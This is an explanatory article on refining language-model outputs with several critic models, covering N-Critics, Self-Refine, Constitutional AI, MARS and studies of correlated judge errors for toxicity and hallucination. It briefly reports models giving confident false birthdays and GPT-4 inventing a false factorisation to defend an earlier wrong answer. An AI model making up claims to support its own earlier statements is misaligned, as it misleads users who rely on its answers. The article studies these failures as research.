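# Refining a language model's output with several critic models: effects on toxicity and hallucination

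## What it means for a model to revise its own output

Refinement with several critics is a method for improving a language model's output without further training. One model, the generator, writes a draft. The critics, which may be other models, differently prompted copies of the generator or scoring tools, comment on the draft, and the generator then writes a new version with those comments in its prompt. In *N-CRITICS* (2023), Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Enterprise described this method and aimed to reduce toxic language and false statements of fact. Versions with a single critic came first, and much of the evidence about why the method works or fails comes from them.

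### Drafts, critiques and rewrites

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) treats the result as a sample from a distribution over whole texts, in which the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The same prompt can therefore give different answers on different runs. Because the input can be any text, a user can include the model's last answer and a list of complaints about it.

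The refinement loop consists of two steps that alternate:

c(t) ~ C(x, y(t))

y(t+1) ~ M(x, y(t), c(t))

Here x is the user's request, M is the generator, C is the critic, and t is the number of rewrites so far. The draft after t rewrites is y(t), and c(t) is the critique of that draft. The sign ~ means "is sampled from". M writes the first draft, y(0), from the request alone. With several critics, c(t) stands for all their comments together. The loop ends when it meets a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds or a critique that lists no problems. Welleck and colleagues give a more general form in which the generator receives every earlier draft and critique, not only the latest pair.

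*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. A user mentions an interest in playing table tennis (x), and the model replies that it must be a great way to socialise and stay active (y(0)). The model then criticises its reply for containing no information about table tennis and showing little understanding of what the user wants (c(0)). It rewrites the reply to mention quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and to ask whether the user has played before (y(1)).

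Neither step changes M, so a generator that has just corrected an error is as likely as before to make it in the next conversation. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, class this process as refinement at inference, when a finished model answers requests, and separate it from training, which alters the model's parameters. Each draft is a random draw, so y(1) would usually differ from y(0) even if the critique were blank. A better second draft therefore does not prove that the critique helped. To test whether it did, an experimenter has to compare the loop with rewriting that uses no critique, or with drawing several drafts.

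### Toxicity and factual error

In practice, "toxicity" often means whatever a particular classifier measures. Mousavi and colleagues used Perspective, a free service that scores comments for publishers and moderators. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude or otherwise disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. The same page lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and other attributes. Each score runs from 0 to 1. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, the score is the probability that a reader would perceive the text as having the attribute. It doesn't measure how severe the text is or whether it is true, so a polite but false statement can score close to 0.

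A factual hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

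Toxicity is generally easier for a critic to detect than hallucination. An insult is visible in the wording, whereas a wrong birthday, such as "15 June", looks exactly like a correct one. The difference is one of degree, because some abuse depends on context that a critic may lack. Even in 2022, models were good at comparing replies by their wording. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that models could pick the better of two replies well over 90% of the time in 221 comparisons, which covered helpfulness and honesty as well as harm.

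Kalai and colleagues make this point precisely. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. For a base model (one fresh from its first training on a large body of text) they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both corrections are small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and ordinary training tends to keep δ low. Spelling has patterns, so a model can learn to sort "Greatings" from "Greetings". Birthdays have none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur there only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

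The critic's job is to sort valid statements from invalid ones. The theorem concerns base models and does not directly limit what a prompted critic can catch, but it gives a good reason to doubt that a model will spot a false date when it lacks the fact that would expose it. Some false statements, however, contradict information the model has. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and supported this with the false factorisation 13 × 745. When the researchers asked separately, the model recognised that 13 is not a factor. It had made up the factorisation to fit its first answer, so a critique could in principle use the model's existing knowledge to catch the error.

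### Exact match and F1

Experiments on factual error often use short questions with a reference answer, because a program can then do the grading. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

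F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the question is "What is the largest lake in Africa?" and the reference answer is "Lake Victoria". The answer "Victoria" is right but has an EM of 0. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. "Lake Tanganyika" is wrong and also has an EM of 0, but its F1 is 0.5 because it shares the word "Lake" with the reference. Papers usually report these scores averaged over all questions and multiplied by 100.

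"I don't know" scores 0 on both measures, the same as a confident falsehood that shares no words with the reference. A loop that replaced false answers with admissions of ignorance would gain nothing on either score, though most users would consider it an improvement. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined also gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### From Constitutional AI to several critics

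Programs that correct the output of other programs predate large language models. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, trace them back to machine translation, where researchers trained separate systems to repair translation errors. Large language models made it possible to replace that training with a plain instruction.

Bai and colleagues used such instructions in December 2022. They started from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. One prompt was a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. It wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They next instructed it to rewrite the reply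 without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the hacking. The researchers wrote 16 principles for these instructions, drew one at random for each round, and collected four revisions per prompt. They used the revisions to train another model rather than to answer users.

The first revision removed most of the harmful content. Over further rounds, harmlessness scores kept rising while helpfulness scores fell. As a control, Bai and colleagues also left out the critique and told the model to revise directly. Small models did worse without the critique, but large models showed no noticeable difference, probably because the instruction to remove harmful content already contained most of the information they needed. Critiques from the largest model were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision improved the response.

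In *Self-Refine* (March 2023), Madaan and colleagues turned the loop into a general method for answering requests. A single model drafts, criticises and rewrites, with a separate prompt for each step and at most four rounds. The critique prompt contains worked examples that steer the model towards comments that name a specific phrase and propose a concrete change. The authors tested the method on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. Their results for GPT-4, the strongest of the three, were as follows.

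| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |

These rows use different measures. The maths score is the share of problems solved, while the dialogue score records which reply GPT-4 itself preferred as judge. None of the seven tasks measured toxicity or factual recall. The loop gained 30 points on the task where a critic can find missing concepts by reading the sentence. It gained almost nothing in maths, where one step can be wrong in an otherwise sound-looking argument. In 94% of the maths cases, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good. When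 an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the maths gain rose to more than 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues also varied the critique. On sentiment reversal, specific comments gave a score of 43.2, generic comments 31.2, and rewriting with no comments 0. On code speed, the same three conditions gave 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, a much smaller spread. So the content of the critique can matter a great deal, but how much depends on the task. Human judges preferred the refined output even to a set of four first drafts, so the gains did not come from more drafts alone. Madaan and colleagues also read through 35 failures in code and maths. They traced 94% to critiques that either put the error in the wrong place or proposed an unsuitable fix, and only 6% to the rewriting step.

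Shinn, Berman and colleagues added a memory in *Reflexion*, also from March 2023. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The actor then starts the task again with the last few lessons, usually one to three, in its prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this reached 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The model wrote its own tests for these problems, and a program ran them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator checked each attempt against the reference answer by exact match, and the agent retried the questions it had got wrong. This is a fair way to study learning from failure, but it is weak evidence that a model can find its own factual errors, since nobody has the reference answer outside a benchmark. *Increasing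 Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a new household agent that still uses this design and keeps up to three such lessons.

Other researchers soon changed the source of the critique. CRITIC, also from 2023, gave the generator access to search engines and code interpreters, and N-Critics, from October of that year, used a group of language models as critics. The models in all these experiments are now far behind the best available, so their scores are outdated, but there are still open questions about where a critique gets its information.

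### Where the critique comes from

"Several critics" can mean three arrangements that are easy to confuse, and the number of critics alone gives little idea of how much new information reaches the generator. Suppose a draft gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June and three critics read it.

The three critics may all be the generator itself under different prompts, say as a fact-checker, an editor and a sceptic. The prompts can direct attention to different parts of the draft, which helps when the fault is visible there. But all three critics use the same parameters, and if those don't contain a fact, such as a date, no prompt will supply it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that more internal computation cannot supply missing evidence or an independent assessment. Revision of this kind is called intrinsic self-correction, and Pan and colleagues found its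 results generally disappointing.

Three different models have a better chance, because one of them may have learned the birthday. Welleck and colleagues count a critique from another model as external because it may add information the generator lacks. How much it adds depends on how much the models differ. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that models with shared biases produce redundant agreement when they criticise one another. Three models that learned from much the same web pages may all lack the birthday, or may all have learned the same wrong one.

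An outside tool can provide feedback that does not depend on a language model's memory. A search engine can return a page with a person's birth date, a code interpreter can run a program and report the error, and a classifier such as Perspective can supply a toxicity score. Each tool helps only with the faults it can detect, so Perspective's score cannot reveal a wrong birth date. The generator must also interpret the result correctly. Tayal and colleagues note that a model may receive accurate output from a tool and still misidentify which part of its draft is wrong.

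## The N-Critics procedure, step by step

N-Critics takes critiques from the generator itself and from other language models, and for toxicity it adds scores from Perspective. Mousavi and colleagues presented it in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and at another workshop under the title *Enhancing Large Language Models with Ensemble of Critics for Mitigating Toxicity and Hallucination*. The short paper centers on an algorithm with three inputs: a prompt x, a generator M and a list of other models. In outline, the algorithm runs as follows.

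1. M writes a first draft, y(0), from x.
2. M and the other models criticise the current draft, y(i).
3. If the critiques show that y(i) is satisfactory, the loop ends and returns y(i).
4. Otherwise, the program uses the critiques to build a new prompt, x′.
5. M answers x′, and its answer becomes the next draft, y(i+1).
6. The program goes back to step 2, unless M has already made four rewrites.

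### Prompts, settings and stopping rules

M writes the first draft from the request and either a few handwritten examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step". This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, is meant to make the model write out its reasoning before its answer.

Mousavi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 throughout. Temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is:

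new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. As T approaches 0, it almost always picks the most probable token. At T = 0.7, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable. The drafts therefore still vary from run to run, as Mousavi and colleagues intended.

In step 2, each critic receives the request, the draft and a question suited to the task. The program then puts the critiques into x′ one after another. In the paper's examples, x′ also contains the original request, the latest draft and an instruction to try again.

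The algorithm doesn't define "satisfactory", but the experiments used a stopping rule for each task. For toxicity, the loop stopped when the draft's overall toxicity fell below 10%. For short factual questions, it stopped when the answer stayed the same for two consecutive corrections. Both rules and the limits on rounds match those in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), which used them with search engines and Perspective.

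| Setting | Toxicity | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | WizardLM-13b | Llama-70b |
| Critics | WizardLM-13b, Koala-13b, Vicuna-13b and Perspective | Llama-70b and WizardLM-70b |
| Maximum number of rounds | 4 | 3 |
| Early stop | Overall toxicity below 10% | Answer unchanged for two consecutive corrections |
| Maximum number of calls | 21 | 10 |

This table lists the toxicity critics according to the most natural reading of the paper, which names Perspective and three chatbots in one place and "Model 1,2, 3 and Main Model" in another. For questions, one of the two critics is the model that wrote the answer, so only one other model comments on it. Mousavi and colleagues had tried smaller critics for this task, but those critics' comments did not help and sometimes made the answers worse.

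The stopping rule for questions tests whether an answer is stable, not whether it is true, so a generator that repeats a false answer stops as early as one that repeats a true one. Gou and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable token on these questions, so a changed answer reflected a changed prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, the model samples its tokens, so an answer can also change by chance.

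### A question about an advertisement

The paper illustrates the loop with one example for each task. The first is a trivia question about what Eva Herzigová advertised with the slogan "hello boys". Llama-70b answers with her name, reasoning that she "was advertised with the slogan".

Two critics output objections to the answer. One is that the answer should be the product or service Herzigová was promoting, not Herzigová herself. The other is that the correct answer is Wonderbra, because she appeared in a Wonderbra campaign with that slogan. The next prompt includes both comments and an instruction to revisit the question, and the generator then answers "Wonderbra".

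The first critic needs no knowledge of advertising, because anyone who reads the question carefully can see that it asks for a product. Its comment might have been enough if the generator already knew about the campaign and had only misread the question. The second critic supplies the answer, so the generator only has to copy it. We can't tell which comment mattered, because the generator saw both at once. For factual questions, the main risk of the method is that a critic may be wrong. If the second critic had confidently named another brand, nothing in the procedure would have checked the claim.

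### A sentence about customer service

In the toxicity example, the prompt is an unfinished complaint about automated phone lines. Its last sentence, about the recorded voices, stops at "don't give a", and the generator continues with "damn about our frustrations or our time" and a remark about endless hold music.

The critiques consist mainly of numbers and labels. One is "57% toxicity of PROFANITY", which follows the template Gou and colleagues used to turn Perspective's highest attribute score into a sentence. Another links the text to profanity at 45%. A third mentions profanity without a number, and a fourth puts toxicity at 25%. The prompt presents them as coming from an "oracle", a "source" and an "augur", and then includes an instruction to write a safer and more fluent continuation without insults, profanity, threats and so on.

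The new continuation begins "thought to our frustrations or the value of our time", which completes the idiom without the swear word. Its toxicity score is 0.035, below the limit of 0.10, so the loop can stop.

None of the critiques identifies the word "damn" as the problem, so the generator has to infer it. That is easy here but would be harder with a veiled insult. The rewrite also changes more than the swear word. The original was a complaint throughout, but the new version ends with the claim that "every interaction is designed to make us feel valued and appreciated". This may be sarcasm, but read literally it reverses the complaint. The stopping rule is based only on toxicity, so the rewrite would pass either way.

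### What the algorithm leaves open

The program joins the critiques into one prompt without weighting them, taking a vote or applying any rule for disagreements. This makes little difference in the customer-service example, because all four critiques object to the same text and the generator can revise it without settling whether 57%, 45% or 25% is the best estimate. Disagreement matters more for facts. If one critique gives "Wonderbra" as the answer and another marks the original answer as correct, the generator, which made the mistake, has to choose between them.

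Mousavi and colleagues also do not say what order the critiques should appear in. Order could matter because language models can be sensitive to where information appears in a prompt. Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) address a related problem in *Refine-n-Judge*, where a model comparing two answers may favour one because of its position. They swap the answers' positions to reduce this bias. N-Critics could similarly shuffle its critiques between rounds.

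A more basic gap is that, outside its two experiments, the paper does not explain how the test in step 3 should turn several critics' comments into a yes or no. The program could require approval from every critic, from a majority, or from only the most reliable one. Newer systems often make the critic give an explicit verdict, which makes the decision reproducible but does not ensure that the critic's judgement is accurate. In *MALLM* (2025), a framework for experiments with several agents, critics must answer "AGREE" if they think a solution is flawless and "DISAGREE" otherwise. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026), which reviews drafts of scholarly papers, scores from 0 to 100 how likely a reputable journal would be to accept the draft. A score below 85, the typical threshold, sends the draft back with up to 1,000 words of comments.

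The algorithm also has no line that returns an answer when the rounds run out. The version by Gou and colleagues returns the last draft, and N-Critics presumably does the same, but the critics never score that draft. In a full toxicity run, they score y(0) to y(3), M writes y(4), and the loop ends. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a rewrite is better than the draft it replaces. Suppose y(0) to y(3) score 0.30, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.18. The program would return y(4) even if it were more toxic than y(1).

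### The cost in model calls

The maximum number of calls follows directly from the algorithm. With N critics and R rounds, the loop needs one call for the first draft, and each round needs N calls for critiques and one for the rewrite:

maximum calls = 1 + R × (N + 1)

For toxicity, 4 critics and 4 rounds give 1 + 4 × (4 + 1) = 21 calls. If one critic is Perspective, 4 of these calls go to a small classifier and 17 to language models. For questions, 2 critics and 3 rounds give 1 + 3 × (2 + 1) = 10 calls.

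Many runs use fewer calls. If the first draft passes the toxicity test, the loop uses only 5 calls, and each rewrite needed to pass adds another 5. The rule for questions saves fewer calls because it can't apply until after two rewrites. On its own, it can cut a run from 10 calls to no fewer than 7. Running the critics at the same time also shortens the wait. A full toxicity run then takes nine consecutive steps, one for the first draft and two for each round.

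The average amount of computation depends on how readily the critics approve. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of how models should allocate computation to a question, ran a version of Self-Refine in which the critic could end the loop. On most questions the critic accepted the first draft, so the run ended after one critique. Those runs used little computation, but the generator revised nothing. *ATLAS* also ran a version with a more sceptical critic, which had to reject drafts until the generator had made at least two rewrites, even if the first draft was correct.

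Some systems reduce computation by using a single critic, and only at the end of a long task. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested this with agents that analyse single-cell biology data. For agents built on open models, the critic improved responses by up to 22%, but this figure covers only responses that were already visibly ill-formed.

Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated calls to several models can cause delays, especially where computing resources are limited. They also note that the quality of the results depends on the open models used as critics, which may share biases or flaws, and that the experiments covered only English. Shared flaws are a practical concern because, according to the paper, WizardLM and Koala both derive from Meta's LLaMA models.

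### Critics with separate jobs

In N-Critics, all the critics get much the same question, whereas several newer systems divide the work among them. *Helping Figures Tell their Story! Paper-Grounded Video Generation Explaining Complex Scientific Figures* (2026) describes a system that writes narration for explanatory videos. Four critics independently check each draft, each for one type of problem, such as a claim the scientific paper does not support or a part of the figure the narration leaves out. Each critic reports the problem, the evidence for it and a suggested revision. Critics with separate jobs are less likely to contradict one another about the same point, but their suggestions can still conflict. For example, adding every missing component makes it harder to keep the narration short and free of repetition.

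*CriticGen* (2026) divides the content of a critique in a similar way. The system first selects criteria that suit the question. For each criterion, it then produces a scoring scale, a score, an explanation, a specific suggested fix and a refined answer. In the customer-service example, it would point to "damn" and propose a replacement as well as report a percentage.

*Artificial Organisations* gives critics access to different information. Its critic judges the draft without the source material, so it cannot accept an unclear passage just because the sources support it. It also cannot check the draft's claims against those sources.

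For toxicity, the most useful second criterion is whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that tests for both. A trained detector marks the harmful words and passes their severity to the generator. After each rewrite, the program measures toxicity and compares the new text with the original using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. If either result misses its threshold, the generator tries again, up to three times.

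In one comparison, adding this reflection step lowered toxicity from 0.35 to 0.25, while BERTScore fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Ratings of the same outputs by a language model showed a small improvement in meaning, so it is unclear whether the step harmed meaning overall. The individual examples are more worrying. In one, the system changed a Chinese sentence that called disabled people a burden on society into one that called them a part of society, which is kinder but no longer what the writer said. The generators were small, with at most about four billion parameters, and stronger models may handle the trade-off better.

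Giving critics different personalities seems less useful than giving them different jobs. In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told some reviewers to be conservative and others to be aggressive. Across five models and three sets of questions, accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. Aggressive reviewers often found fault with correct answers, and their comments led to unnecessary changes.

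### Merging critiques before the rewrite

The main purpose of *MARS* was to organise critics more efficiently. An author model answers a question, and several reviewer models read the answer without seeing one another's comments. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, explains its decision and gives a confidence score. A meta-reviewer model then resolves conflicts between the reviews and removes repetition. If it rejects the answer, it sends the author model one set of reasons and suggestions. Wang and colleagues argue that the author model can then revise its answer without sorting through overlapping or contradictory comments.

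One example is a word problem about the weights of four dogs. The author correctly works out that the last dog weighs 22 times as much as the first, which weighs 10 pounds, but then sets this product equal to 10 and concludes that the last dog weighs 10 pounds. One reviewer points out that the author recalculated a weight already given in the question. The other rejects the answer but says only that the calculations contain errors. The meta-reviewer combines the two reviews and tells the author to recalculate from the correct weight, and the author arrives at 220 pounds.

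The merging step adds one call per round, so the maximum becomes 1 + R × (N + 2). With the N-Critics settings, that would be 25 calls for toxicity and 13 for questions. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the computation required, however, because some calls are much longer than others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini used 677 tokens per question when it answered once and 7,903 with *MARS*. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 48.3%. A debate in which the models repeatedly read and answered one another used 17,083 tokens and reached 47.5%.

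*MARS* therefore used about 12 times as much computation as a single answer for a gain of five percentage points, and less than half as much as the debate for about the same accuracy. The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because each figure is an average of three runs with 100 questions each. Wang and colleagues did not compare the meta-reviewer with a version that simply joins the reviews, as N-Critics does, so their results support the whole arrangement but do not show how much merging the reviews contributes.

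A meta-reviewer also creates a single point of failure. If it rejects a correct answer, it can mislead the author even when some reviewers approved. Wang and colleagues tell the author to keep its answer if it disagrees with the rejection, but they acknowledge that this does not always prevent the problem.

Other systems merge the critiques differently. In *ReviewGrounder* (2026), which writes reviews of scientific papers, the model that merges the critiques also does the rewriting. It receives the paper, the first draft and the evidence that other agents have gathered, and produces the final review.

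In *MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), when several models have written a critique, they vote for the best one instead of merging them all. They can choose among rewrites the same way. The system, which removes unsupported claims from summaries, first checks each sentence and then criticises only the faulty ones. Wan and colleagues found consistent gains when models selected from a list, but not when each model read the others' versions and revised its own. With selection, a program can easily tell when the models agree, because they only have to name the same item, but a useful point in a rejected critique never reaches the generator.

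### Keeping the best draft

Even with better critiques, a loop can replace a good draft with a worse one. *MARS* has this weakness too, since it returns the most recent answer when the rounds run out. For toxicity, the program can avoid this by storing every draft with its score, scoring the last one as well, and returning the one with the lowest score. This needs only one extra call to the classifier.

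Factual accuracy and general quality have no such ready-made score, so a model has to compare the drafts. In *Refine-n-Judge*, a model rewrites an answer and then judges whether the new version is better. If it is, the model rewrites that version next. If not, the loop ends and keeps the old version. The loop runs for at most ten rounds. Cayir and colleagues designed the method to produce training data, but it works equally well for answering requests. In their examples without a judge, answers kept getting longer without really improving.

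They also compared the method with picking the best of ten separate answers. The loop averaged 3.4 rounds, and GPT-4 preferred its final answer 98.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that language models prefer the loop's text, but weaker evidence that the answers are more accurate, because model judges can favour long answers and text in their own style. Cayir and colleagues penalise length to reduce the first bias.

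Stopping at the first failed rewrite also has a drawback, because one unlucky draft ends the search even if the next would have been better. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), the critic can continue from the latest image, go back to an earlier one or start again. In one case, the system had placed a flamingo in a rainforest, as the prompt required. The critic later returned to the previous image and prompted for a livelier flamingo with its wings spread. The same three choices would be possible for text.

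The choice can also be made at the end. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes several first drafts and revises each a fixed number of times, after which a judge ranks all the versions and returns the top one. With one first draft and four rewrites, for instance, the judge ranks five versions, and the test compares the winner with the one the same judge picks from five drafts written without critique. The first result divided by the second measures whether refinement helped, and a ratio below 1 means that drawing more drafts would have been better.

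## How much each further critic adds

The benefit of a second critic depends on it failing on different drafts from the first. This can happen because it has information that the first lacks or because two equally informed critics make different mistakes. Mousavi and colleagues reported that adding critics beyond the fourth did not reduce toxicity further, and the arithmetic of combining verdicts gives one reason to expect such a plateau.

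### From three verdicts to one decision

Suppose that three critics each miss 30% of faulty drafts and raise a false alarm on 10% of sound ones, and that their errors are independent, so one critic's mistake on a draft doesn't make the others more or less likely to make one. The program still needs a rule for turning three verdicts into one decision.

If any single objection triggers a rewrite, a faulty draft gets through only when all three critics miss it:

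misses = 0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%

false alarms = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%

If a rewrite needs a majority, at least two critics must go wrong for the panel to go wrong:

misses = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or 21.6%

false alarms = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Majority rule catches more faulty drafts than a single critic and sends back fewer sound ones, but it still lets through more than a fifth of the faulty drafts. The any-objection rule catches nearly all the faulty drafts but sends back more than a quarter of the sound ones.

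For toxicity, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because a miss lets an insult reach the reader, while a false alarm adds a few model calls and perhaps makes the output blander. The any-objection rule therefore suits toxicity, as long as something also checks that the rewrite keeps the meaning.

For facts, false alarms are more dangerous, because an objection to a correct answer may lead the generator to abandon it. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are false, and rewriting corrects a third of the false answers sent back but spoils a third of the true ones. A single critic sends back 14 false answers and 8 true ones, for a net gain of 2 correct answers. Majority rule sends back about 16 false and 2 true, for a net gain of between 4 and 5. The any-objection rule sends back 19 or 20 false answers but also about 22 true ones, leaving slightly fewer correct answers than before. These rates of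 correction and damage are invented, and the ranking would reverse if the generator rarely changed its correct answers when challenged.

N-Critics passes every comment to the generator, including a mistaken objection from a single critic, so it works more like the any-objection rule than a vote.

### When critics fail together

Real critics aren't independent, if only because they share training data and find the same errors hard to spot. The phi coefficient, φ, measures how far two critics' errors coincide:

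φ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two critics' error rates. If their errors are independent, φ is 0, and if they always go wrong on the same drafts, it is 1. With k critics and an average φ over all pairs, the effective number of critics is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. The average of k equally correlated measurements fluctuates as much as the average of n_eff independent ones.

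In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average φ of 0.391 among nine well-known language models. At that value, three critics are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, four to about 1.8 and nine to about 2.2. Adding more critics would never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The effective number describes votes in general, not the miss rate under a particular rule. Calculating that rate requires an assumption about how errors cluster. The following table applies the beta-binomial model, a standard choice in which some drafts are harder than others for every critic. It uses the error rates from the earlier example and sets φ to 0.391 for both misses and false alarms.

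| Rule for a rewrite | Misses, independent | Misses, φ = 0.391 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic objects (only one in use) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Any of three objects | 2.7% | 11.9% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Two of three object | 21.6% | 27.8% | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| All three object | 65.7% | 50.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

Correlation between the critics' errors brings every figure closer to that of a single critic. Majority rule lowers the miss rate by only about two percentage points, while requiring three times as many critic calls. The any-objection rule still catches many more faults than one critic would, but it misses over four times as many as it would if the critics' errors were independent.

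### Nine judges against the best one

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three datasets had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and the majority label was treated as the correct answer. On a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two model replies.

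To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli simulated judges whose votes had the same error patterns at each level of difficulty but were otherwise independent.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
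| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the prediction and did not clearly beat its best member on any test. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated (φ = 0.603). Rewording the prompt and changing the temperature barely affected the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On MNLI, removing any one of six of the nine judges made the panel more accurate.

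More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did little to close the gap. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy, which raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using the correct answers, scored 70.7%. Across the four tests, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Weights based on the correlations closed about a fifth of it on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

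The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without labelled examples. Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. If someone had picked Claude for its SNLI result, it would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, below the panel. A panel is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a user who has no labelled examples. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

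Kohli's judges vote on labels, whereas critics in a refinement loop write comments. If eight critics pass a false answer and one objects, the objector would lose a vote, but if its comment names the right fact, the generator may recognise it and use it. The figure of about two effective votes therefore doesn't limit what nine written critiques can contribute. The result does carry over to faults that every critic overlooks, since the generator gets no comment to act on. It also means that unanimous approval is weaker evidence of a sound draft than it seems, and a generator that rewrites until a whole panel of scorers approves may end up with a draft whose fault they all miss.

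### Why stronger models share more mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the problem on a much larger scale, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This differs from φ, which measures whether two models get the same questions wrong but not whether they choose the same wrong answer.

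When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture.

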